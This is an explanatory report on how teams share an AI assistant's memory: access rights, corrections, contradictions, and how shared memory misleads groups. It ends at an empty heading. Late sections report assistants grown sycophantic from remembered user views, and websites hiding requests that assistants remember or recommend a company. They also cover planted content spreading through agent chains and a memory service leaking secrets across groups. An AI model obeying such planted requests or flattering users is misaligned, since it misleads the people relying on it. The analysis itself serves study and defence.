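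Reading the team's records doesn't help the team learn about a newcomer such as Elif. In *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles* (McCarter and Sheremeta, 2013), 192 students played a game in groups of four, where everyone's earnings depended partly on the lowest number anyone chose. Players earned the most when all four chose a high number, so each had to trust the others. Halfway through, most groups swapped two players with another group. The newcomers' arrival lowered trust, which led to worse results. Seeing records of earlier play reduced the harm only when the newcomers and the old players could see each other's.

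A shared memory gives information in one direction. Elif can look up two years of the team's decisions, but her colleagues can't use it to learn about her previous job. People in an office have easier ways to build trust than the players in the game, who were anonymous and couldn't talk. Still, adding an entry about what Elif can do would take very little effort, and it would give the others a reason to consult her about something other than data.

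New people can also be useful because they don't share the group's past. In *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, Choi and Thompson (2005) moved members between groups during a series of creative tasks. These groups produced more ideas, and more kinds of ideas, than groups with fixed membership. If Elif reads the team's reasons for every old decision before she has thought about the work herself, some of that benefit could disappear. She could spend a day listing whatever looks strange to her before asking the assistant about it.

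### When the newcomer is a machine

AI agents that join teams can also inherit working rules. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents that write software together propose rules after repeated failures, for example that a second agent must review any change to a shared interface. Once approved, a rule belongs to the organisation and applies to whoever has the role, so it stays in force when the agent that proposed it is replaced.

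The researchers then gave a different software project to new agents with empty private memories. The agents' programs scored 25.4% for correct behaviour without inherited rules, 34.6% when the agents received the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software also applied the rules, for instance by checking for a review. For Ana's team, the text version would be a memory entry about Northside's records. The stronger version would be billing software that required approval from the person responsible for data before Ben could move the invoices. The experiment involved only AI agents, so it is weak evidence of how much either version would help Elif.

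A team might instead replace a departing person with a machine. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2023) tested this with a console game in which two players gather ingredients for a recipe. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024) reports that 110 pairs played 12 rounds, and an AI player replaced one member of some pairs after the sixth round. Over the next six rounds, those pairs gathered three fewer ingredients on average than pairs that stayed together.

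The AI player could beat the vast majority of human players, according to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*. But the people playing with it were worse at anticipating its movements, bumped into it more and became less productive. Highly skilled teams suffered no harm, and the effects were largest in the short term. For most pairs, losing the habits they had built up with a particular partner outweighed the gain in ability.

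This result comes from an earlier period of AI in teams. The AI player came with the game, and nobody could explain a plan to it or ask what it was about to do. Expectations may also have played a part. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams performed worse with a supposed AI teammate even though a human expert was controlling it. Attitudes may be different when people can talk to the AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, professionals reported more positive emotions when they used generative AI, and their solutions were balanced whatever their professional background.

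### How an assistant leaves

A team rarely loses an assistant all at once. It may lose access for an afternoon, lose the model but keep the memory, or get a new model that uses the old memory entries differently.

An outage is the mildest form of loss. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers were partly unavailable for many hours. A team in case (c) would have spent that day without eight of its 12 facts and got them back afterwards. Whether this matters depends on whether the team needs those facts that day. Ana can wait a day to learn Northside's invoice date, unless the invoices are due that evening.

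When a company retires a model, the memory can survive, because it isn't part of the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after many had complained. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026. Saved memories in ChatGPT belong to the account rather than to one model, so the users who complained had not lost them. They complained because they had got used to how GPT-4o responded, much as the players had got used to a partner.

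An assistant's memory can also change form while the product continues, as Claude's did when Anthropic replaced the running summary with notes for most users. A new format can make entries easier to find and correct, but it can't restore details the old one left out.

A new model may also interpret the same entry differently. "Northside's invoices go out on the fifth" could be a rule, a description of current practice or a note about one month. The old model may have asked Ben before changing the date, while the new one changes it at once. The team then loses a habit it relied on, even though nobody has deleted anything.

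*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of switch. A direct switch is complete once the new system is in place, so it takes only the work of installation. A function-preserving switch must also keep the required responses available, within set limits on input and work. The paper adds that shared storage can preserve an ability when participants change, but that relying on a component's existing responses can make that component hard to replace. For Ana's team, a successful switch would mean that the new assistant can still explain Northside's invoice date without Ana spending an hour supplying the background again.

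Moving to another company's assistant is harder because the team can't count on the memory staying where it is. With the import method that Anthropic introduced for Claude in 2025, a user asked the old assistant to write out what it had stored, then pasted the text into Claude. This can carry over only the preferences and facts that the old assistant writes out. The text may leave out where a fact came from, and it can't carry over the rules about who on a team may see that fact.

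The method also works only if the old assistant is still running. If the company has closed the account or withdrawn the product, the team can no longer ask the assistant for what it saved. A team can avoid this by regularly exporting the assistant's memory, with names and dates beside the facts, and keeping the copy somewhere the provider doesn't control. In case (c), a copy at the end of each month would reduce the worst single loss from eight facts to one (a departing colleague's unrecorded fact), plus anything the assistant had saved since the last copy.

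## Who can read, add to, correct and delete the shared memory?

A team can copy its assistant's memory every month only if someone has the right to export it, and product documentation is often unclear about that right. Reading, adding, correcting and deleting entries raise the same problem. Ben may be able to read an entry about Northside but not change it, while the Northside receptionist mentioned in it may not know it exists.

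A team's members, its administrator and their employer are usually principals, which means the assistant acts on their authority and they have particular rights over its memory. The vendor that runs the assistant may have rights too. The receptionist isn't a principal, though the law may give her rights over information about herself.

### What two products allow

SpaceXSI's guides for users and administrators describe some of these rights for Team Bots. The main sources for Tencent's Team Memory are Kerner's article and a company press release, AAP's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days*. A question mark means these sources don't specify the right.

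| Party | Read | Add | Correct | Delete | Export | See provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Bots: member | Team memory, through the Bot's answers; own private memory | Yes, but team entries need approval | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Team Bots: person described | A member: own private memory. An outsider: ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Team Bots: owner or Manager | What teammates taught the Bot for the team | Yes, and approves what teammates add | ? | ? | ? | ? |
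| Team Bots: employer's administrators | Entries: ? Chats: yes, on the Enterprise plan if switched on | Rules that all members' Bots follow | ? | ? | Chats only, as for reading | A log of Bots' actions, on the Enterprise plan |
| Team Bots: vendor | ? | ? | ? | Its terms decide how long it keeps data | ? | ? |
| Team Bots: the Bot | Team memory and the current user's private memory | Yes, without asking first | ? | ? | ? | ? |
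| Team Memory: member | Own items and those shared with them | Yes; new items start private | ? | ? | ? | The hub records it; who can see it: ? |
| Team Memory: agent | Items that it has permission to use | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Team Memory: person described, administrator, employer, vendor | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Most of the gaps concern changes to existing entries. SpaceXSI is clearer about personal Bots, whose users can ask in chat what the Bot remembers, tell it what is out of date, or tell it to forget something. But no screen lists the entries, so if the Bot leaves one out of its answer, Ana has nothing to check the answer against.

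SpaceXSI keeps each person's chats with a Team Bot private from teammates, but perhaps not from the employer. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can turn on an export of users' messages and the assistant's replies, and SpaceXSI's guide for administrators mentions no exception for Team Bots. An administrator might therefore be able to read the chat in which Ana gave the Bot a wrong date, but would have no documented way to correct the resulting entry.

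A duplicate of a personal Bot has the same skills and routines but none of what the original learned, so copying a Bot doesn't back up its memory. Deleting a Bot erases its memory, but files it made can remain on the computer that all of a user's Bots share.

Tencent's documents say more about who can read an item. Kerner lists four visibility tiers:

- Private items are readable only by their owner.
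- Team items are readable by anyone on the team.
- Restricted items are readable by the users, roles or agents that the access rules allow.
- Agent items go to one specific agent within a team.

According to AAP, each item also has an owner, a version, a status and a usage history. But Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation about how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already used, or what happens when two agents' memories disagree. The tiers would keep Ben from reading Dana's private note but wouldn't help him if a note she shared was wrong.

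Spotter, ThoughtSpot's assistant for questions about company data, has a memory in which some entries are shared rules that apply to everyone, such as a rule that revenue excludes returns. What a user teaches Spotter about themselves applies only to that user. People with permission to manage Spotter can manage its memory only for the datasets they can read.

### Deciding what Ben's assistant may read

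Access control determines who may do what with an entry. The simplest kind gives each person a role. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes three roles: owners control the whole workspace, stewards can edit its results and task instructions, and viewers can ask questions and add their own data but can't change the original.

Roles become awkward when several people use several agents and each agent can open different files. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this situation. The system keeps one list of the agents each person may use and another of the resources, such as databases or folders, that each agent may open. Both lists can change at any time. Every memory entry has permanent tags that record who contributed it, which agents produced it, which resources they used, and when it was created.

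The system also has two tiers. The private tier holds entries that only the person they came from can see, and the shared tier holds entries that may reach others. When agent *a* answers user *u* at time *t*, it may draw on entry *m* only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

A(m) is the set of agents that produced the entry, and A(u, t) is the set of agents the user may use now. R(m) is the set of resources behind the entry, and R(a, t) is the set of resources the answering agent may open now. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set.

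Suppose a contracts agent reads the folder of signed contracts and records in the shared memory that Northside must give 90 days' notice. Ben asks a billing agent how soon Northside could leave. The billing agent may use the entry only if Ben has access to the contracts agent and the billing agent has access to the folder. If Dana later grants both, the entry becomes available without anyone sharing it again. If she then withdraws either one, the billing agent stops using the entry, though Ben may still remember the answer.

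This rule's weakness is that the tags record which tools produced an entry, not how sensitive its content is. Suppose Ana types a clinic director's confidential remark into a chat with a general agent that opens no resources. R(m) is then empty, and because the empty set is a subset of every set, the second condition always holds. The remark could reach anyone who may use that agent, unless the system puts it in the private tier or removes the sensitive part before sharing it. The experiments used a language model to remove or disguise sensitive details, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes can lead to breaches.

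The researchers tested the system with simulated users. In one experiment, five users asked overlapping questions about 609 news articles. With shared memory, the agents consulted their sources up to 61% less often than with separate memories, and average accuracy stayed above 90%. In another experiment, the researchers gradually granted permissions and then withdrew them, repeating the same 100 questions. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use. This is good evidence that the permission lists work, but the researchers didn't describe anyone trying to extract a restricted fact from the text of a shared entry.

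Where the software checks permission also matters. *AIM* (2026) describes a system that applies the rules in the search index, so the model never receives another user's private entries and isn't relied on to withhold them. Tencent Cloud's documentation describes a different shared-memory product, in which the database checks every record against its visibility level and read-only members can't add anything.

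A label alone doesn't give this protection. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns that storing a field with an entry doesn't automatically make every search filter on it. It also advises against fetching a limited number of results and filtering them afterwards. If a search returns the ten best matches and Ben may see only one of them, he gets just that one, even if the eleventh match was the entry he needed and he was allowed to see it.

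A team member may have permission to add an entry that the team shouldn't keep. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats what to keep as a separate decision about which candidate entries become shared, lasting and able to shape what agents do. Ana may be allowed to tell the assistant that Northside seems unhappy with the new invoices, but if that becomes a team entry, all four assistants may start treating Northside as a client about to leave.

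### Four failures and a live test

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, name four ways in which a memory shared by many agents can fail:

- In unauthorised leakage, an agent retrieves something it has no right to see, such as a support agent finding notes meant for the finance team.
- In stale propagation, an update doesn't reach every agent, so one changes a customer's address while another goes on using the old one.
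- In contradiction persistence, two incompatible entries both remain available, and an agent that finds both has no principled way to choose.
- In provenance collapse, nobody can trace an entry to its writer, source or date.

The researchers tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, on 30 May 2026. Their own group built it, but they did publish its faults. They used a single customer account and did not compare MemClaw with any other product, so the results describe one service on one day.

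A test for leakage used four groups of six agents and eight saved secrets, and every agent searched for every secret. In 164 of the 192 attempts, the agent had no right to the secret. When agents requested only their own group's memories, the search still returned the secret in 72 of those 164 cases (44%). It also missed the secret in four of the 28 cases where the agent was entitled to it.

Agents could also fetch an entry directly by its identifier. For these requests, MemClaw identified the requesting agent but checked only whether the entry belonged to the same customer, so an agent with low clearance could fetch an entry from another group. The service's operators fixed this the next day, and in a repeat test none of 36 such requests succeeded.

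The repeat test didn't cover searches, so it provides no evidence about the 44%. In a separate experiment, none of 80 searches by agents outside a group returned that group's facts. Margalit and colleagues don't explain why this result differs so much from the 44%.

MemClaw did better on delays and provenance. Agents found new facts from their own group in 117 of 120 cases, and in a closer test of eight facts, each one turned up in the first search after the service saved it. The researchers also built 50 chains of four entries, each leading from an observation to a hypothesis, a fix and a check. They could follow all 50 back to the start and identify the right writer at every step.

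In the test of contradictions, two of MemClaw's features conflicted. MemClaw rejects an entry that is almost the same as an existing one, to avoid duplicates. It also checks for contradictions, but only after saving the new entry, and then marks the older one as superseded. "The service runs in Frankfurt" and "The service runs in Dublin" are almost the same sentence, so the duplicate filter can reject the second before it is checked for contradictions.

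The researchers tried to save 200 pairs of contradictory entries to MemClaw, which rejected 206 of the 400 entries. It accepted both entries in only 90 pairs, and in all 90 the newer entry superseded the older. Some of the rejected entries were exact duplicates caused by the limited variety of the test sentences, and the researchers couldn't separate these from real contradictions. The test therefore doesn't show how often MemClaw would block a real update.

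The memory's filter can reject an update as a duplicate, and the person making the update may never find out. If Ben's assistant tries to save a new price and gets back an error meaning "duplicate", it might tell him that the new price is already in the memory. One suggested fix is to check for contradictions before duplicates when an entry states its subject, property and value separately. Another is to make the duplicate filter less strict for such entries.

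### One price, two entries and a summary

Suppose a supplier called Marlow sends text-message reminders to the clinics' patients. On 2 March, Ana records that Marlow charges 4 cents a message. On 10 March, Chen's assistant uses her entry to calculate, for a budget summary, that 50,000 messages a month will cost $2,000. On 20 March, Ben records a price of 5 cents, which would bring the monthly cost to $2,500.

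The team's response should depend on why the entries differ. Marlow may be raising its price on 1 April, in which case Ana's entry was right and Ben's supersedes it. Ana may have misread the price list, in which case her entry needs correcting. Or Marlow may have offered her 4 cents in confidence and now want the team to delete any record of the offer.

| What has to change | Supersession: the price rises on 1 April | Correction: the price was always 5 cents | Deletion: the team may not keep the 4-cent offer |
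|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's entry | Keep it, valid until 31 March | Mark it as wrong and stop using it in answers | Erase it, including old versions |
| Ben's entry | Make it valid from 1 April | Apply it to earlier months too | Keep it, without any mention of the offer |
| Chen's summary | Recalculate from April | Recalculate every month | Remove the $2,000 figure |
| Copies in private memories, files and exports | Update those about April or later | Correct all of them | Erase all of them |
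| Plans and messages based on the price | Tell people whose plans run past March | Tell everyone who relied on it | Ask recipients to delete it |

An entry that replaces another needs to include the date the new fact starts to apply as well as the date someone recorded it. If the software retires Ana's entry as soon as Ben saves his, anyone who checks the March bill against the memory will find a price of 5 cents and think Marlow charged too little.

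A search for the old price won't find the summary, because it contains "$2,000" and not "4 cents". To find it, the software needs a link from the summary to Ana's entry. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes a memory that never rewrites an entry's content. When an agent summarises or changes something, the software creates a new entry and links it to its sources, so a request to erase a source can also remove everything that depends on it. Chen could lose a whole budget this way because one line used Marlow's price. Rebuilding the summary without that line would be better, if the team still has the other figures.

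Deletion has to reach the summary too, because anyone who knows the number of messages can work out the price:

$2,000 ÷ 50,000 = $0.04

The links can also limit who sees a summary. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), only people who may read every source of a derived entry may read the entry itself. If everybody may see the number of messages but only Ana and Dana may see the price, only Ana and Dana get the summary. Whenever somebody searches, the software also checks the sources that an entry directly cites, so if Ana later restricts her entry, the others should lose access to the summary too. A report based on Chen's summary might still be visible to them, because it cites the summary and not Ana's entry.

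Other traces have no link. Chen may have read the summary and told his assistant that reminders are cheap enough to give away, and the assistant may have saved that as a decision. Dana may then have offered Northside free reminders. Correcting the price won't change the decision, and no software can take back the offer. Ding and colleagues list such commitments among the things an always-on agent has to keep traceable, and warn that a deleted record can survive in entries derived from it.

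A team also has to know what each reset or delete option removes. Resetting a conversation with a Grok Bot doesn't erase the bot's memory, and deleting a conversation with Claude doesn't erase the notes made from it. Ana could do either and wrongly think she had deleted the price. *GateMem* (2026) tested usefulness, access control and forgetting together and found that even systems built for the purpose struggle.

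### Who decides which entry is right?

The simplest rule, which MemClaw follows, is that the latest entry wins. But a newer entry isn't always true. Ben could have copied 5 cents from last year's price list. The rule works well for facts that change often and are recorded promptly, such as who is on duty. It fails when somebody records old information late, and it lets a careless remark replace something a colleague checked.

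Letting the recognised expert decide avoids some of this. Dana handles contracts, so her entry about a supplier's price could outrank Ben's. *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* (Wang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in SpaceXSI's sales team, where the people who know each job best help to build and maintain its Team Bot.

But the rule repeats any mistakes in the group's directory. Dana may be the listed expert on the Marlow contract, while Ben, who pays the bills, is the first to see that Marlow has raised its price. The software would then keep Dana's old answer over Ben's newer and better one. The team also has to name a new expert whenever one leaves, or the software will keep ranking that person's old entries first.

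A reviewer could look at both entries before the team relies on either. SpaceXSI requires the Bot's owner or a Manager to approve what a Team Bot learns from teammates. Review catches obvious mistakes and makes someone responsible for the decision. But a reviewer who sees only "4 cents" and "5 cents", with no price list or date, has to guess. Review also takes time, and while Ben's entry waits for approval, everyone else's assistant keeps using Ana's. A busy reviewer may eventually approve everything, in which case the team is still following the latest-entry rule, but with a delay.

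The model could decide by itself, using the wording, dates and sources of both entries. It can do this for thousands of entries that no person would have time to read, and it might find that the prices don't conflict because one is for March and the other for April. But the model has no other evidence, so if the entries don't show which price is right, it might choose the more confidently worded entry or report 4.5 cents, a price Marlow has never charged.

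Some systems use a fixed rule to choose between entries instead of leaving the choice to the model's judgement. MAP-Graph multiplies each entry's relevance to the question by a trust value based on where the entry came from. If Ana's entry has a relevance of 0.9 and a trust value of 0.5, it scores 0.45. Ben's, with 0.8 and 0.9, scores 0.72 and ranks higher. According to the paper, this formula doesn't measure whether an entry is true. It makes the choice predictable, but people may still disagree about who should set the trust values.

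*Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) deals with conflicts between an individual's memories and the team's. Its system, HiCoMER, is designed to track which entries are still valid and prefer those when it answers, because an old personal note may match a question well but contradict what the team has since agreed. That would help if Chen's assistant still had its own copy of the 4-cent price after everyone had accepted the new one. It would not help before then, while the team still agrees on the wrong price and only Ben knows it is wrong.

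How to settle a disagreement between entries depends on what they record. For a price, the supplier's current price list should override anything a member or a model remembers. For a decision, such as whether reminders are free, the entry should name whoever had the authority to make it. If there is no such source or person, the assistant can give both entries with their writers and dates, and leave the disagreement open. For example, if Ana asks what Marlow charges, the assistant can tell her that she recorded 4 cents on 2 March and Ben recorded 5 cents on 20 March, so she can ask Ben about the difference.

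## How does a shared memory come to mislead the group?

The two prices for Marlow's reminders at least gave Ana a reason to ask Ben a question. If Ben had never recorded his price, the assistant would have told all four colleagues that a message costs 4 cents, and they would have had nothing to compare it with. A shared memory is most likely to mislead a group, usually without anyone intending it, when it contains a wrong or misplaced entry and nothing that contradicts it.

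### One wrong entry, many readers

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited 400 memory entries that AI systems had written from two sets of long test conversations. Between 17% and 21% of the entries claimed something that the original conversation didn't support, even after the researchers had searched it for evidence that the entry didn't cite.

Some unsupported entries combine facts that are each true. In one of the paper's examples, a user moved to Boston and had a new job. An entry that says the user moved because of the job adds a cause that needs its own evidence. Similarly, an assistant might learn that Northside changed its invoice date and hired a new bookkeeper in March, and save "Northside changed its invoice date because of its new bookkeeper". When the bookkeeper leaves, Ben may move the date back, relying on that entry.

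Software that selects memory entries for being relevant, new or recent can't catch a false one. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that a false fact can score as well as the true one on all three, so the software has to compare the entry with its source. The paper adds that the harm continues because a search that works properly will keep finding the false entry and supplying it as evidence.

An error can pass from one AI agent to the next. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a simulation with four agents in a row, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini. The researchers put misleading content into the first agent only. Without protection, this content affected the final output in 75 of 100 runs, even though the last agent's job was to validate the work. All four agents showed signs of it in only 39 runs, so the error often reached the final output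 without being visible at every step.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that models tended to correct planted facts that conflicted with what they had learned in training, but not planted preferences. A model doesn't learn from training when Northside's records are complete, so a team probably can't count on the model to notice a mistake about the team's clients.

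### One person's rule in another person's work

An entry that is correct for one user can mislead another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant saves this definition. When a later user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the assistant applies the saved definition and gives the wrong number.

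The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who stated it. They paired each one with up to three later tasks that an assistant using GPT-4o had done correctly without the convention. Adding the convention to the shared memory or conversation history changed the outcome in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases and in 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace. On one of the hospital databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing ones, so the user would have had almost no sign that something was wrong.

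These rates show that an older model often failed to notice that a rule belonged to somebody else. They don't show how often the problem would occur in an office, because the researchers chose tasks that each convention could plausibly spoil. Suppose Ana counts a clinic as active if it logged in this quarter, and Dana counts it as active if it has a signed contract. If the assistant saves Ana's definition without her name, Dana's list of contracts to renew could leave out clinics that are still paying.

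But keeping everything separate would lose useful knowledge. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a memory that shares procedures between users but takes preferences only from the current user's own memory. With all four models they tested, this worked better on average than giving each user only their own procedures and preferences. The gains were modest. On websites, for example, the share of steps an agent got right rose by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. For Ana's team, this would mean sharing the steps for producing a list of active clinics and asking each person what "active" means.

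### Details that disappear in rewriting

Many systems save space by rewriting older entries into summaries or general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested the effect of doing this repeatedly. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to abstract puzzles, then used the lessons to solve puzzles. On 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory, its average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without the lessons, 55.1% after one round of updating them and 38.5% after ten rounds.

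The repeated rewriting seems to have caused the damage. On a smaller set of 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 stayed at 100% when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it dropped to about 53% by the tenth round. The researchers found that rewriting could remove the conditions under which a lesson applied. In an office, "Northside's records are complete on the third, except in January" could become "Clinics' records are complete on the third", which is wrong for Northside in January and perhaps for every other clinic.

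In a longer test where agents managed their own memory, one model ended up worse than it was without memory and another ended up better. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. The tasks were puzzles, and facts about clients may survive rewriting better or worse than lessons about puzzles do.

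Rewriting can also change how strong a statement is. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a user's preference can become more extreme with each summary. "Dana prefers short contracts" might become "Dana rejects long contracts". Even an accurate rewrite may be harder to find than the original text. *Memory Tax* (2026) describes cases in which software split the evidence into several entries, surrounded it with unrelated details or changed its wording, so that a search returned it later.

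*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that these losses speed up, because a mistake in one summary affects what the software retrieves for the next. A system that keeps the original records can go back to them, so its errors should stay roughly level.

### Old entries that still match the question

If Northside moves its date from the third to the sixth and the memory stores both dates, the assistant may keep using the old one because nothing marks it as expired, a problem Ding and colleagues warn about.

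*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would follow outdated preferences, using invented users whose preferences had changed. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the full conversation, it followed an outdated preference in 16% of cases. When it used one of seven memory systems instead, it did so in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the system.

A model can still answer incorrectly when its search finds the updated entry. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model using the memory product Mem0, answered correctly in 53% of cases when the search returned only the updated preference, but in 26% when it returned both the old and updated versions. The two sets of cases contained different questions, so the old entry may not explain the whole gap. The result still suggests that a team shouldn't expect the model to work out which of two dated entries is current.

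### Answers bent towards a remembered view

Language models can be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear instead of what the evidence supports. A neutral question gives a model little to agree with, unless the model has a memory of the user's opinions.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave several models a memory profile of each student and asked for advice on personal conflicts. Another model judged whether the answers were too agreeable. Compared with providing no history, providing the profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

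Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, used questions with accepted answers. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, stored them in three commercial memory systems, and then asked five models a related question. They counted how often a model that had been right without any history switched to the user's mistaken answer. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

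| What GPT-5.2 had from the earlier conversation | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Entries saved by Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Entries saved by MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Entries saved by Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The full conversation did little harm because it included the other side of the argument. The researchers trace much of the problem to the step that saves entries, which tended to keep what the user had said and drop the assistant's replies. With Mem0, whether the assistant had supported or challenged the user's mistake made almost no difference. But when the user admitted the mistake, the average rate for moral questions dropped from 42% to 7%.

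Both studies gave a model memories about the person it was answering. When a team shares a memory, Ben may also get answers biased towards Ana's opinions. If Ana once said that Marlow is unreliable, and the assistant saved that but not Chen's reply that the team's own software was at fault, anyone who asks about suppliers may get Ana's view. With separate memories, each person may instead get an assistant that agrees with them, which could make a disagreement harder to settle.

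Some of the entries that help a team find its experts could also increase sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) lists a user's claimed expertise as one of three triggers, along with strong beliefs and statements about identity. Ana can learn whom to ask from the entry "Dana knows contracts", but the same entry could make the assistant accept Dana's view of a contract without checking it. *OP-Bench* (2026) describes another form of sycophancy, in which the model confirms a memory that isn't in its store. If Ben asks whether the team agreed to free reminders, and the assistant wrongly says yes, he may act on a decision that nobody made.

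### Three colleagues, one source

If only Ana has a date wrong, she may mention it to Chen, who may correct her. If the wrong date is in a shared memory, Chen may have got it from there too and not notice the mistake. A shared entry has more readers who could notice a mistake, and one correction can fix the answer for all of them, but both advantages depend on somebody still knowing the subject independently of the memory.

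Suppose Dana wants to know whether Northside's records are complete on the third or the sixth. She considers both dates equally likely and asks Ana, Ben and Chen. In the first case, each of them learned the date separately and has a 90% chance of being right. In the second, all three looked it up in the same memory entry, which also has a 90% chance of being right.

If the three learned the date separately, the chance that all of them are right is:

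0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

and the chance that all of them are wrong is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

They therefore give Dana the same answer 73% of the time, and the chance that this shared answer is wrong is:

0.001 ÷ (0.729 + 0.001) = 0.0014, or about 1 in 730

If all three repeat one entry, they always agree, and the chance that they are wrong is still 1 in 10.

| What Dana hears | Three separate sources | Three copies of one entry |
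|---|---|---|
| All three give the right date | 72.9% | 90% |
| They disagree | 27% | 0% |
| All three give the wrong date | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 10% |

Dana hears three confident answers whether or not they come from copies, but a unanimous answer is 73 times as likely to be wrong when they do. With copies, she also loses the disagreements that would have given her a reason to check. Agreement rises from 73% to 100%, so someone who judges a team by how often its members agree would see the shared memory as an improvement.

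One separate source removes much of this risk. If Ana and Ben repeat the entry but Chen has read Northside's message himself, Dana has two sources, and the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong falls to about 1.2% (0.01 ÷ 0.82). Asking where each person got the date would help her more than asking a fourth colleague.

The copies can also be saved back into the memory. Ana looks up the date in the memory and tells Ben, and Ben's assistant saves "Ana confirmed that Northside's records are complete on the third". The store now contains two entries under two names, although nobody has checked the date. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) analyses a simple version of this loop, in which an agent retrieves some of its past records, answers a question and saves the answer as a new record. In that model, the agent's own earlier answers can become a misleading majority, and the first few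 steps determine whether the store ends up at one extreme or the other.

People can also reinforce what an assistant remembers without meaning to. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations by Kaneko and colleagues in which an assistant repeated or assumed something in a user's profile, and the user's reply then strengthened the profile. If the assistant greets Ben as the team's data person and asks him a question, and he answers without correcting it, the assistant may take his answer as confirmation of that role.

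### Steering by members, outsiders and vendors

A member with something to gain can exploit the same weaknesses deliberately, for example by adding entries that favour them. Suppose Ben and Chen both hope to lead a project on clinic data. Ben, who once repaired a data import, tells the shared assistant to remember him as the person to ask about urgent data problems. The assistant starts sending those problems to Ben, he gets more practice, and after a year the entry is partly true. His colleagues would find the entry hard to challenge, and Ben may believe he was only correcting the record.

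So far, the evidence for this risk comes more from people's incentives than from documented cases. Access rules offer little protection, since Ben is allowed to add entries. In 450 trials, Lum and Zhang never saw their system let one agent retrieve another's private entries. But they point out that the system controls who can see an entry and doesn't check whether it is true, so a malicious agent could still corrupt the assistant's information about a user.

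Attempts by outsiders are better documented. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. Some websites had buttons that offered an AI summary of the page but also carried a hidden request for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in the links they reviewed. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

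The report is good evidence that companies have tried this, but weaker evidence of harm, because Microsoft didn't measure how many assistants saved the requests or how many people followed a biased recommendation. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

A team has more to lose from a misleading memory than a single user does. If Ana asks for a summary of an article on Marlow's website, the assistant might save "Marlow is the most reliable reminder service" to the team's shared memory. Months later, Dana asks it to compare reminder services and sees Marlow at the top of the list. Dana never visited the website, so she has no reason to suspect that it influenced the ranking, and Ana may have forgotten the article.

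A vendor has more influence than either, because it decides what its assistant saves and which entries the model sees. These choices affect the answers even if the vendor doesn't intend to steer anyone. In the experiment on moral questions, the same model switched to the user's view more than twice as often with Mem0's default settings as with Zep's. A team choosing between the two on price could not have known this.

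Vendors can also draw on information that a team never put into the memory. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's whole web search history and that Meta's AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram to tailor its answers. A vendor that sells advertising would have a further reason to rank some entries above others. This is a possibility rather than a finding about any company, but it would be hard to detect from outside. Ana could find and delete a planted recommendation, while a change in ranking might leave nothing in the memory to inspect.

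### What the defences catch

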